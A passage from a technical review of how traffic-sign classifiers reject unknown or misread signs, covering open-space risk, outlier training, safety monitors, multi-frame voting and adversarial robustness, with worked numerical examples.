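If a classifier labels a region of 100 units as "stop" and only five are near stop signs from the training set, the open-space risk is 95%. Scheirer and colleagues propose training a classifier by minimising this risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training data. Minimising the risk shrinks the region labelled "stop", and the error term keeps it from shrinking so far that the classifier misses real stop signs.

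A classifier that divides the space with a single flat boundary has a high open-space risk. Scheirer and colleagues draw a ball around the training data and a much larger ball around that, and count everything between the two as open space. With d features, the open-space risk is roughly 1 − (inner radius ÷ outer radius)^d. If the outer ball is twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is 75% with two features and 99.9% with ten. Image classifiers use hundreds of features, so nearly all of the space they label "stop" with such a boundary is far from any stop sign.

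Their own method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so the class occupies only the slab between them. As the outer ball grows, the slab's share of it falls towards zero. Mahdavi and Carvalho object that the slab still doesn't enclose the class, because it extends without limit between the two boundaries.

Volume is also a poor guide to where unknown signs will appear. A new prohibition sign probably lies close to the known ones, so a classifier could have almost no open-space risk and still misname it. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula for this risk as only one possible definition, and it doesn't include how serious an error is or how common each class is.

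### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes more confident as inputs get stranger. These networks are built from ReLUs, simple functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input.

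If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the scores change linearly and the gap between the top two almost always keeps growing. Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between scores. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives the leading label 73% confidence, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves away from everything in the training set, so no confidence threshold can catch these inputs.

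Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't move away from the training data without limit. They could still construct images within the normal pixel range that the classifier labelled with high confidence. High confidence is therefore not evidence that an image resembles the training data, but the result doesn't show how often a classifier will confidently misread a sign on the road.

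Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the distance to stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all labels when an input is far from all of them. For ReLU networks, they added noise images to the training, half of them made by shuffling the pixels of training images, and penalised the network for being confident about any label on these images. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest confidence and trains on that. This version lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, with similar accuracy on the original task.

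Another remedy is to use the raw scores. Sun and Dong (2023) report in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* that two research groups found raw scores better than softmax shares for identifying unknown classes.

### Can a trained catch-all class cover signs it has never seen?

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that a softmax over only the known classes has no output for "none of these". A catch-all class provides one, but what it catches depends on its training examples. Geng and colleagues distinguish known unknowns, which the developers have collected as negative examples, from unknown unknowns, about which the network gets no information in training. Training on known unknowns produces an explicit "other" class, but the training objective doesn't determine how the network will classify an unknown unknown.

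Scheirer and colleagues quote Zhou and Huang's observation that "each negative example is negative in its own way." This is why a network whose "other sign" class is trained on leftover examples can learn to reject blurred images and text panels but still misname a clear image of a prohibition sign that isn't among its listed classes.

Supporters of outlier training reply that the examples needn't include every unknown. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors with a large auxiliary collection of outliers and found that they became significantly better at detecting kinds of anomaly that weren't in it. The characteristics of the collection affected how well this worked.

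Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested the idea on street scenes. They took a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car and retrained it on 2,975 street images, mixed in each round with 297 everyday photographs of objects outside its classes. For these photographs, they rewarded the network for spreading its probability evenly over the known labels rather than teaching it an extra label. An even spread has the highest possible entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the system marked pixels above an entropy threshold as unknown.

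The retrained network was better at finding unexpected objects on the road in two datasets. High entropy can also produce false alarms, so Chan and colleagues added a simple second model to filter them out. Together, the retraining and the filter cut detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline. Some of the test objects, such as traffic cones and styrofoam, had no counterpart in the training photographs, so the network did generalise. Others, such as dogs, were similar to objects in the training photographs, which included cats.

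Earlier researchers had used the unlabelled objects in the street dataset as their outliers. Chan and colleagues found that this approach failed to generalise to the other datasets, and blamed the lack of variety among those objects. Mapillary's "other-sign" class may have the same weakness, because it also consists of whatever the listed classes left out of street photographs. Unlisted signs are also harder to detect as outliers than styrofoam, because they share a shape, colours and setting with the listed ones.

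Training the network differently on negative examples may help. Dhamija and colleagues proposed two training objectives that use examples from some negative classes. Both push the network to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when the input is unknown, and one also makes it respond more weakly to unknown inputs than to known ones. These objectives handled unknown inputs significantly better in tests on digits, letters and small photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that is guaranteed by construction to outweigh the known classes far from the training data. This addresses the problem shown by Hein and colleagues' theorem, but the guarantee holds only far from the training data, so it does not cover an unlisted sign that looks like a listed one.

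In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) judged the techniques of the time insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. The later results on street scenes show that outlier training can generalise to outliers that weren't in the training examples, but they don't show that it generalises to every unlisted sign.

### Novelty and error are different things

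A rejector can flag unfamiliar inputs or likely mistakes, and the two only partly overlap. Sun and Dong separate semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where a known class has a new appearance. An unlisted sign is a semantic shift, so any specific name the classifier gives it is wrong. A stop sign with unusual lettering is a covariate shift, and the classifier may well read it correctly. Glare can also make the classifier misread an ordinary 80 sign as a 60.

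In this invented example, a classifier names 1,000 crops and a monitor detects every unfamiliar one without a single mistake.

| | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | 940 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar sign or appearance | 30 | 10 |

The monitor rejects 40 crops and scores 100% as a novelty detector. But the classifier had named 30 of those crops correctly, and 20 of its 30 errors remain because those signs looked familiar. The selective error rate falls only from 3% to 2.1%. A rejector that could detect errors directly would reject just the 30 misnamed crops and leave no errors.

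*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* traces part of this problem to the system's design, since a separate monitor that shares no information with the classifier can't learn where the classifier tends to go wrong. More training data won't always stop a classifier from confusing one known sign with another. If a crop is so small that a 50 sign and a 60 sign produce the same pixels, even the best classifier has to guess or reject.

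The vehicle is worse off without the 30 correct but unfamiliar readings. If one of them is of a hand-painted stop sign at roadworks, a strict novelty monitor replaces the correct "stop" with the default action.

### How the share of unknown signs changes the meaning of a rejection

How often a rejection is right depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose a rejector catches 95% of unknown inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of known signs. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, it catches 95 of the 100 unknowns but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 known signs. Only 95 of its 590 rejections, or 16%, are right.

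| Unknown share of inputs | Correct rejections | False rejections | Share of rejections that are right | Share of accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 66% | 6,270 | 170 | 97% | 9.3% |

The last row uses the share of boxes outside the named classes in Mapillary's dataset. At that share, 97% of rejections are correct, but the accepted names are less reliable because the rejector accepts 330 unknown signs along with 3,230 known ones. The same rejector can therefore seem to reject too many signs on one road and too few on another.

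The share of unknown signs among the classifier's inputs depends on the rest of the system as well as on the road. A detector that looks only for round signs with a red rim sends few direction panels to the classifier, and a minimum box size removes many unreadable signs. Crossing a border could raise the share suddenly. On a test set where half the inputs are unknown, 95% of rejections would be right, but this figure wouldn't apply to a car where one input in 100 is unknown.

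The number of missing classes can't be used in place of the share of signs on the street that belong to them. Scheirer and colleagues define the "openness" of a problem as 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes)), where the target classes are those the system has to recognise. If a classifier is trained to recognise 400 sign types and tested on 1,500, the openness is 35%, whether the other 1,100 types make up 1% of the signs on the street or most of them.

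Whether rejecting is worthwhile depends on how common unknown signs are and how much harm each outcome does. Suppose every rejection makes the car slow down, which does 1 unit of harm, and every false name given to an unknown sign does H units on average. With unknowns at 1%, the rejector prevents 95 false names but causes 590 slowdowns, so it reduces total harm only if H is above 6.2. With unknowns at 66%, H needs to be only slightly above 1.

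If the car ignores rejected signs instead, correctly rejecting an irrelevant object does no harm, but falsely rejecting a known sign can do a lot. Suppose unknowns make up 1% of inputs, all of them irrelevant, and 2% of the 495 falsely rejected signs are stop signs. The car then ignores about ten stop signs. If each does 100 units of harm, the total is about 990, and the rejector reduces overall harm only if giving an unknown a false name does more than about 10 units of harm on average.

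## Still-image experiments on rejecting unknown and misread signs

Many researchers have tested rejection on single pictures. The best methods rejected pictures of unrelated things almost perfectly, and a simple confidence threshold removed most misreadings of known signs. Detectors did far worse with unlisted signs, which look much like the listed ones.

### Rejecting one real sign in twenty

Kressel, Lindner and colleagues (1999), at DaimlerChrysler's research centre in Ulm, described a two-stage system in *Hypothesis verification based on classification at unequal error rates*. One program picks out image regions that might contain a sign, and a classifier then judges each region. A region may show a sign, a familiar kind of "garbage" such as another round object, or something the developers never anticipated. The classifier mistook garbage for a sign less than 0.5% of the time and rejected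 5% of real signs as garbage.

Kressel and colleagues wanted as few false signs as possible and were willing to miss a fairly large share of real ones. They considered a 5% rejection rate tolerable because the system uses all the pictures taken as the car passes a sign, so a sign rejected in one picture can still be recognised in another. If the pictures were independent, the classifier would reject only one sign in 8,000 three times in a row. The true rate must be higher, because a faded sign or one behind a branch looks bad in every picture.

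Even a low false-positive rate produces frequent false signs, because most regions contain no sign. Suppose the first program passes on ten garbage regions a second. The classifier then reports a false sign every 20 seconds at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and every two seconds at 5%.

### A confidence threshold against a trained monitor

*Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of rejecting German signs. Its classifier, a small network of a 1990s design, misread 9.52% of the 12,630 test pictures. Other researchers had already brought the error of similar networks below 1% by preparing the training pictures better, a step that Scholz and colleagues deliberately left out. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

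One method was a softmax threshold, which rejected every picture that the classifier labelled with less than 80% confidence. The other was a monitor, a separate network that predicts from the picture whether the classifier will do badly on it. To train the monitor, Scholz and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training pictures, ran the classifier on them and calculated its loss on each. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. They marked every picture with a loss above 0.005 as one to reject.

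That limit of 0.005 corresponds to a p of 99.5%, so the monitor learned to reject even pictures that the classifier names correctly with 99% confidence. A wrong answer always has a loss above 0.69, so a limit just below that value would separate right answers from wrong ones much better. But when Scholz and colleagues tried a limit of 0.6, the monitor didn't learn the distinction properly, apparently because too few training pictures had a loss above that.

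| | No rejection | Softmax threshold | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named correctly, share of all pictures | 90.48% | 82.87% | 53.21% |
| Named wrongly, share of all pictures | 9.52% | 2.29% | 2.11% |
| Rejected, share of all pictures | 0% | 14.81% | 44.69% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Share of rejections that removed an error | – | 49% | 17% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. The monitor left slightly fewer wrong answers than the threshold but accepted far fewer pictures. Dividing the wrong answers by the accepted pictures gives 2.29 ÷ 85.2 = 2.7% for the threshold and 2.11 ÷ 55.3 = 3.8% for the monitor, so a name that passed the monitor was less reliable than one that passed the threshold. The monitor still did better than chance, since rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have left 5.3% wrong.

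Scholz and colleagues defend the monitor because it caught errors at every level of confidence. The threshold missed about a quarter of the classifier's errors because their confidence was above 80%. Confident errors are especially dangerous because the rest of the vehicle will rely on them. But both methods left almost the same number of errors undetected, so the monitor probably missed many of the less confident errors that the threshold caught.

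The monitor also rejected every picture of three sign types, each of which made up less than 1% of the dataset. Kressel and colleagues' reason for tolerating rejections doesn't hold for these signs, because the monitor would probably reject another picture of the same sign too. If the vehicle ignores rejected signs, it will ignore these three types nearly every time. The overall coverage of 55% doesn't show this, so researchers should report coverage for each sign type.

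*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why a sign may be unfamiliar to a classifier. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions that engineers designed a European car for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The classifier may also fail to learn a particular sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The three rejected sign types fit the second reason, and Scholz and colleagues suggest that a better balance of training pictures could solve the problem.

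Confusion between speed limits hardly fell, although confusion between other groups of signs did. Two types of danger sign had a clearly higher error rate with the monitor, and Scholz and colleagues could not explain why. All the test pictures showed known types of sign, so the experiment did not test either method on unknown signs.

### Scoring a monitor by the errors it catches

Scholz and colleagues judged their monitor by the classifier's mistakes, but other researchers often judge a monitor by how well it separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the second measure can replace the first. The paper defines a classifier's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right. An ideal monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. Retraining the classifier can change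 its scope, so developers may then need a different monitor even if the roads and the training pictures stay the same.

Guérin and colleagues used their knowledge of which dataset each picture came from to simulate a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar picture and accepts every familiar one. The pictures were small images of animals, vehicles, everyday objects and house numbers, not road signs. In 18 tests with pictures from new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar picture.

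Novelty detection did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered images of known classes. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A novelty detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct classifications for each error it removed.

The share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 1% of known signs, and 1% of its inputs are unknown. Among 10,000 inputs, it misnames all 100 unknowns and misreads 99 known signs. A perfect novelty detector catches only the 100 unknowns, about half of the errors. If unknowns make up 66% of the inputs, as in Mapillary's dataset, it catches more than 99% of the errors.

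Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 scenarios. The monitors ranked differently for catching errors than for detecting novelty, so a developer who chooses the best novelty detector may not get the best protection against errors. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training pictures, including the few that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that simply leaving those few out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

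The earlier *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scored monitors in both ways. Rejecting an ordinary picture that the classifier has misread counts as a mistake in novelty detection but as a success for the system. The benchmark tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than random rejection. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), researchers working on vision-based aircraft landing adopted the distinction between novelty and error.

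### Checking the name against shape and colour

A road sign's type determines its shape and colour, which allows a check that isn't possible for most objects. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) use this to detect unknown inputs in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*. They train three networks on the German signs, one each to name the sign, its shape and its colour. A rule for each of the 43 classes gives the expected combination. For example, a sign named "stop" should be a red octagon.

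A strict version would reject every input that breaks a rule, but the shape and colour networks also make mistakes, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier give each rule a weight learned from pictures of known signs. An input's suspicion score is minus the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. If the weights add up to 100, an input that satisfies every rule scores −100. The stop-sign rule has a weight of about 4.9, so a round object that the classifier labels "stop" scores about −95.1, which is higher and therefore more suspicious.

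The method then multiplies this score by the share of known signs that an ordinary novelty detector rates at least as unusual as the input. A score of −100 becomes −50 if that share is half, but −1 if it is only 1%, and scores closer to zero are more suspicious. An input can therefore raise suspicion because it breaks a rule or because the novelty detector rates it unusual.

The ranking score in the table is the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher suspicion score than a random known sign, so guessing would give 50%. For the error rate, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, then measure the share of the other group that it gets wrong.

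| Detector on German signs | Ranking score | Error rate at the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour rules alone | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble of classifiers alone | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Rules and ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% |
| Rules and ensemble, with outliers in training | 99.95% | 0.13% |

The rules alone have a fairly good ranking score but an extremely high error rate, probably because every input that satisfies all the rules gets the same score. The detector therefore can't separate a known sign from an unrelated picture that also satisfies them. If nearly all known signs satisfy every rule, a ranking score of 86% implies that roughly a quarter of the unrelated pictures did too.

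The check also needs separate networks. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier built the three classifiers on one shared network, the ranking score of the rules alone fell to 53.6%, little better than guessing. They had expected this because classifiers that share most of their parts tend to make matching mistakes. If the shared network detects something octagonal in a picture of a tree, the sign classifier may output "stop" and the shape classifier may output the matching "octagon". Merging the networks to save computing power would therefore lose most of the check's benefit.

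The unknown inputs in these tests were scenes, plants, animals, everyday objects and random noise. An unlisted road sign could easily pass the shape and colour rules. If the classifier mistakes an unlisted round prohibition sign with a red border for a listed one, the sign still has the shape and colour the rule requires. The rules would help more when the classifier confuses sign families, for example by calling a triangular warning sign "stop". They might also reject a faded stop sign, which drivers must still obey.

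### Why unrelated pictures are an easy test

Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, distinguish two kinds of unknown input. They call an unlisted sign a "novelty" because it is the same kind of object as those in the training pictures. A patch of background or a picture of a dog is an "anomaly". They argue that novelties are harder to detect and that researchers had mostly studied anomalies.

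They showed the difference with a network trained on the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7. Its softmax confidence was low for house numbers, which look different from handwriting, but it was overconfident about the new handwritten digits 1, 5 and 9. They then trained a network to place pictures of the same class close together and those of different classes at least a set distance apart. The house numbers now lay well away from the known digits, but the new handwritten digits were still too close to them.

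Adding unknown examples to the training improved the separation. Masana and colleagues used the digits 0, 3, 4 and 8 as unknowns and trained the network to keep them at a distance from the known digits. They never compared two unknown examples with each other, so the training did not push the network to group them, as a single "other-sign" label would. They also tested their approach on Chinese signs from the Tsinghua-Tencent dataset and reported good results for both detecting unknowns and naming known signs.

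The benefit of a better network may also depend on how similar the unknown inputs are to the known classes. With unrelated pictures as the unknowns, the error rate of Kirchheim and Ortmeier's ensemble at the 95% setting fell from 10.1% with the weakest of four network designs to 0.28% with the strongest. With unknowns that resemble known classes, Chen and colleagues sometimes found that stronger networks did worse. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an upgrade that helps reject stray objects will also help reject unlisted signs.

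Chen and colleagues' method, EGUR-A, checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class that the classifier has chosen, whereas a threshold method checks only whether the score is high enough in general. EGUR-A combines evidence from known examples of that class with a measure of what the known classes as a whole leave unexplained, and it sets the balance between them without using any unknown examples. When the methods compared rejected the same share of known inputs, EGUR-A accepted substantially fewer unknowns with high confidence.

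They have not shown that this works on road signs, but the problem does occur with them. Mishra and colleagues' classifier confidently labelled an unlisted blue board with white text as a direction sign, because the board looked like the direction signs in the training set.

### Unlisted signs from another region

In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) ran a more direct test on real signs. They wanted to know what happens when a detector trained in one region is used in another. Mapillary's dataset doesn't give the region of each picture, so they grouped its 400 named classes by how often the signs appear in the same pictures. They treated one group of 230 classes as known and the other two groups, of 55 and 115 classes, as unknown. They removed every picture containing an unknown class from the training set.

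The detectors had to find each sign and either name it or label it "unknown". Hosoya and colleagues tested three methods built for this task and two ordinary detectors with a simple added rule, which compares the scores of the two most likely labels. For Faster R-CNN, one of the ordinary detectors, the rule labels a sign "unknown" if the top score is less than three times the second. Scores of 60% and 25% would give "unknown", while 90% and 5% would give the top label.

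| Method | Known signs | First unknown group | Second unknown group | Both unknown groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 51.8 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| VOS | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| ORE | 41.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| FCOS with the simple rule | 41.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with the simple rule | 48.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

The figures are average precision out of 100. OpenDet did best, but it averaged only 9.9 over the three tests on unknown signs, compared with 51.8 for known signs. It trains the network to group known classes tightly, so that unknown ones should fall in the gaps between them. VOS and ORE did worse, even though they used some examples of unknown signs to adjust their settings. Hosoya and colleagues concluded that no method was good enough for practical use.

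Average precision falls when a detector misses a sign, draws the box badly or labels a known sign "unknown", so a score of 9.9 doesn't mean that the detector rejected 9.9% of the unknown signs. The test of box position was stricter than in Mapillary's own benchmark, but it applied equally to known signs, so it can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from how common each group was. The score for both unknown groups together was higher than for either alone, probably because false "unknown" labels lower the score less when more of the signs really are unknown.

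Similarity between the signs probably explains much of the rest. In the same study, the best average score was 41.8 for unknown animals and 27.0 for unknown bird species. If the training pictures also contained some of Mapillary's many "other-sign" signs without labels, the detectors may have learned to treat unlisted signs as background.

The detectors often drew two boxes around one sign, one with a known name and the other marked "unknown". A vehicle that received both would need a rule for choosing between them. Hosoya and colleagues instead intended the detector to report unknown signs to the system's administrators, who could then collect pictures and retrain it. Finding only some of the unknown signs is useful for that purpose, and a delay does little harm, whereas a car approaching a sign needs an answer within seconds.

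An added "unknown" class can work much better when the unknown objects look different from the known ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to insert unusual objects, such as animals and household items, into street pictures. They trained a detector to find these objects and give them one extra label. In real pictures, it found 85% of the obstacles on the road, compared with 3% for VOS and 26% for an ordinary detector whose boxes all counted as "unknown". The new detector scored 40.6 on known objects, slightly below the ordinary detector's 42.2.

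About half of the detector's "unknown" boxes in the obstacle test were false alarms, which would be a problem if the vehicle braked for each one. Training on examples of unknown objects also depends on how closely those examples resemble the unknowns the detector meets later, so pictures of animals on the road may do little to teach it about unlisted signs. Pictures of signs left out of the taxonomy would probably help more.

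### Voting and statistical monitoring

Another way to detect a doubtful reading is to train several different networks and check whether they agree. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested three networks on 6,315 pictures of German signs. In their majority vote, a label needs more than half of the votes, so if all three networks disagree, the system gives no output, which amounts to a rejection.

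They list missing output as a hazard, because the vehicle might not respond to an important sign. But in the experiment they replaced every missing output with the answer from the least accurate network, so the results don't show how many signs the vote would have rejected or how many errors those rejections would have prevented.

Gao and colleagues' preferred method always names the sign. It adds up the three networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes. The researchers gave every possible confusion between two signs a penalty of 0, 1 or 10, depending on how dangerous they considered it. The method was right 98.40% of the time, compared with 98.13% for the best single network, and it made 11 of the most serious errors instead of 17. A difference of six errors in more than 6,000 pictures could be chance.

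The penalties also affect which errors count as serious. Gao and colleagues gave no penalty for reading a stop sign as a general danger sign or as "go right", although a car that made this mistake might fail to stop. All three networks also learned the same 43 classes, so they could all give the same wrong label to a sign outside those classes.

*Toward Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) proposes a monitor called SafeML II and demonstrates it on German signs. The monitor measures how far the statistical distribution of incoming data has moved from that of the training data, and its procedure includes a human. Because a distribution describes many values together, this approach seems better suited to noticing a lasting change, such as a dirty camera or a new country, than to rejecting a single sign. A car approaching a sign would also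 rarely have time to wait for a person's judgement.

### Altered pictures

An attacker could try to make a known sign look unknown or make something irrelevant look like a known sign. *HALO* (2025) tested both with digitally altered pictures. The known pictures were German signs, and the unknown ones were close-ups of textures. Most methods worked well on the original pictures but much worse on the altered ones. The table uses the same ranking score as above, on which guessing would give 50%.

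| Training method | Signs altered to look unknown | Textures altered to look like signs |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 4.75% | 14.95% |
| ALOE | 77.61% | 73.47% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 76.21% |
| ATD | 92.23% | 92.54% |
| HALO | 98.32% | 98.33% |

Outlier exposure (OE), the training with extra outliers that helped Hendrycks and colleagues detect new kinds of anomaly, did far worse than guessing in this test. When a real sign had been altered to look unknown, the detector gave it a higher anomaly score than a texture in about 95% of comparisons. Rejection trained only for ordinary unknowns can therefore reject real signs as well as accept unknowns, although methods designed to resist alteration did much better here.

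The textures were unrelated to road signs, so the strong results for HALO may not carry over to imitation signs or unlisted real ones. The alterations were also digital, and an attacker who changes a physical sign has less control over the image because distance, angle and light vary as the car approaches.

Gao and colleagues found that altered pictures also cause ordinary misreadings. In their tests on German signs, a mild form of alteration barely affected the best single network, but a stronger one reduced its accuracy from 98% to 55% and raised the number of the most serious errors from 16 to 118. Combining three networks made the system more resistant.

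If a vehicle ignores rejected signs, an attack that gets a stop sign classified as "other" has much the same effect as removing the sign from the road. The attacker doesn't need to make the classifier mistake it for a particular sign. If the vehicle slows down for every rejected sign, the same attack can cause needless braking when used on signs that don't require it, but the vehicle still approaches the stop sign more slowly.

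## Tests on video and in moving vehicles

A moving car gets many views of each sign, and the later ones are usually better. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* that a sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels. The same sign would be about 33 pixels wide at 60 metres and 100 at 20 metres, so a classifier that rejects it at 60 metres may well recognise it at 20.

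The benefit of extra views depends on how they are combined and whether their errors are correlated. Suppose a car gets five views of each sign. Its classifier rejects 5% of views of known signs and gives a wrong label to 5% of views of unlisted signs, always the same wrong label for a given sign.

| Rule | Known sign never gets its name | Unlisted sign gets a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any name that appears once, independent errors | 0.00003% | 23% |
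| Require the same name in three of five views, independent errors | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Either rule, if all five views fail together | 5% | 5% |

A system that accepts a name given in any single view of a sign will almost never reject a known sign, but each view of an unlisted sign is another chance to misname it. Voting across views reduces both kinds of error if errors in different views are independent. On real roads they are partly linked, because an unlisted sign that resembles a listed one at 60 metres may still resemble it at 20.

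Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues (2009), in *Modular Traffic Signs Recognition Applied to On-Vehicle Real-Time Visual Detection*, tested an early system that looks for circles or rectangles, rejects those without readable digits, and typically reports a speed limit only after two or three nearly successive frames agree. In 150 minutes of French video with 281 speed-limit signs, it read 250 correctly, missed 29 and misread two. It never reported a limit where there was no sign. Overall, it reported a limit for about 90% of the signs, and fewer than 1% of those reports were wrong. The researchers chose footage from around the moments when signs were visible, so it contained less sign-free driving, where false alarms can also occur, than an ordinary trip.

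Another option is to ignore distant signs. The model car in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) discards any sign more than 0.85 metres away, equivalent to 8.5 metres at full scale, and then takes a majority vote over recent frames. A full-size car at 50 km/h covers 8.5 metres in 0.6 seconds, so it would need to read signs from much farther away.

Voting also requires a tracker that links successive views of the same sign. Many trackers use a motion model in which objects move steadily across the image, but a sign grows by only 5% as the car approaches from 200 metres to 190 and doubles in size between 20 metres and 10. The tracker may therefore lose the sign when the view is best and start a new track without the earlier readings. Lazar and colleagues run two motion models side by side to follow this uneven growth, and report far fewer broken tracks.

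### How much ten views are worth

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE measured the benefit of voting. They used 1,307 series of pictures taken as a car approached German signs, added simulated rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, and tested the classifier on runs of ten pictures.

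The classifier misread 7.89% of single pictures. A majority vote over all the pictures so far lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth picture. Part of the improvement at the tenth picture came from the sign appearing larger, since single readings also became more accurate as the car approached.

A vote over ten pictures, with a 7.89% error rate per picture, was wrong in about one series in 27. If the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong in fewer than one in 1,000. Most of the simulated defects, such as a steamed-up lens, lasted for the whole series and so caused the same mistake repeatedly.

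A system that rejects uncertain signs also needs an estimate of how reliable the vote is. Groß and colleagues compared several ways of combining the uncertainties of the individual readings, where a reading's uncertainty is the estimated probability that it is wrong. The table's example has three readings with uncertainties of 10%, 5% and 20%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of that score due to underestimating the error rate.

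| Method | Combined uncertainty in the example | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the uncertainties | 0.1% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 5% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 20% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Learn from features of the series | Depends on the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplication, which assumes that errors are independent, was by far the most overconfident method. Its Brier score was still better than that of the cautious method, which takes the highest uncertainty. A developer who looked only at the Brier score could therefore choose a method that makes the vehicle rely on wrong sign names.

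The learned method uses a decision tree. Besides picture quality, the tree uses the number of readings, the share that agree with the vote, the number of different labels so far, and the certainty of the agreeing readings. It sorts cases into groups and gives each group an upper limit on its error rate, at 99.9% confidence. The most reliable group had a limit of 0.72% and contained 65.9% of the cases. A vehicle that accepted only the labels in this group would reject about a third of the cases, though some of these would be early views of signs that it could accept later.

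All the pictures showed listed signs, and Groß and colleagues left out the part of their design that checks whether the classifier is operating outside its intended conditions. An unlisted sign could mislead the learned method, because ten identical wrong readings look like strong agreement.

### How Edge-TSR handles "unknown"

Edge-TSR, the dashboard system by Mishra and colleagues, combines voting with a lock that holds a label steady. Its classifier has 41 classes from INTSD, an Indian night-time dataset described by Mishra and Lone (2025) in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*. One class, "unknown", contains 1,773 examples of signs that the annotators could not identify because of blur, glare, small size or an obstructed view. Separate classes cover advertisements, damaged or pasted-over signs, and diversions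 and other road warnings. The network therefore learns from the "unknown" class to recognise unreadable signs rather than clear signs of an unlisted type.

The system applies these rules to the five readings that it keeps for each tracked sign:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The track has no locked label | The system outputs the most frequent label, which may be "unknown" |
| One sign name has at least three of the five readings and a mean confidence above 60% | The system locks that name |
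| "Unknown" has at least three of the five readings | The system outputs "unknown" but does not lock it |
| The track has a locked name and new readings are "unknown" | The system ignores them and keeps the name |
| The track has a locked name and a different name has at least three of the five readings | The system switches only if the new name's mean confidence is more than 5 percentage points higher |

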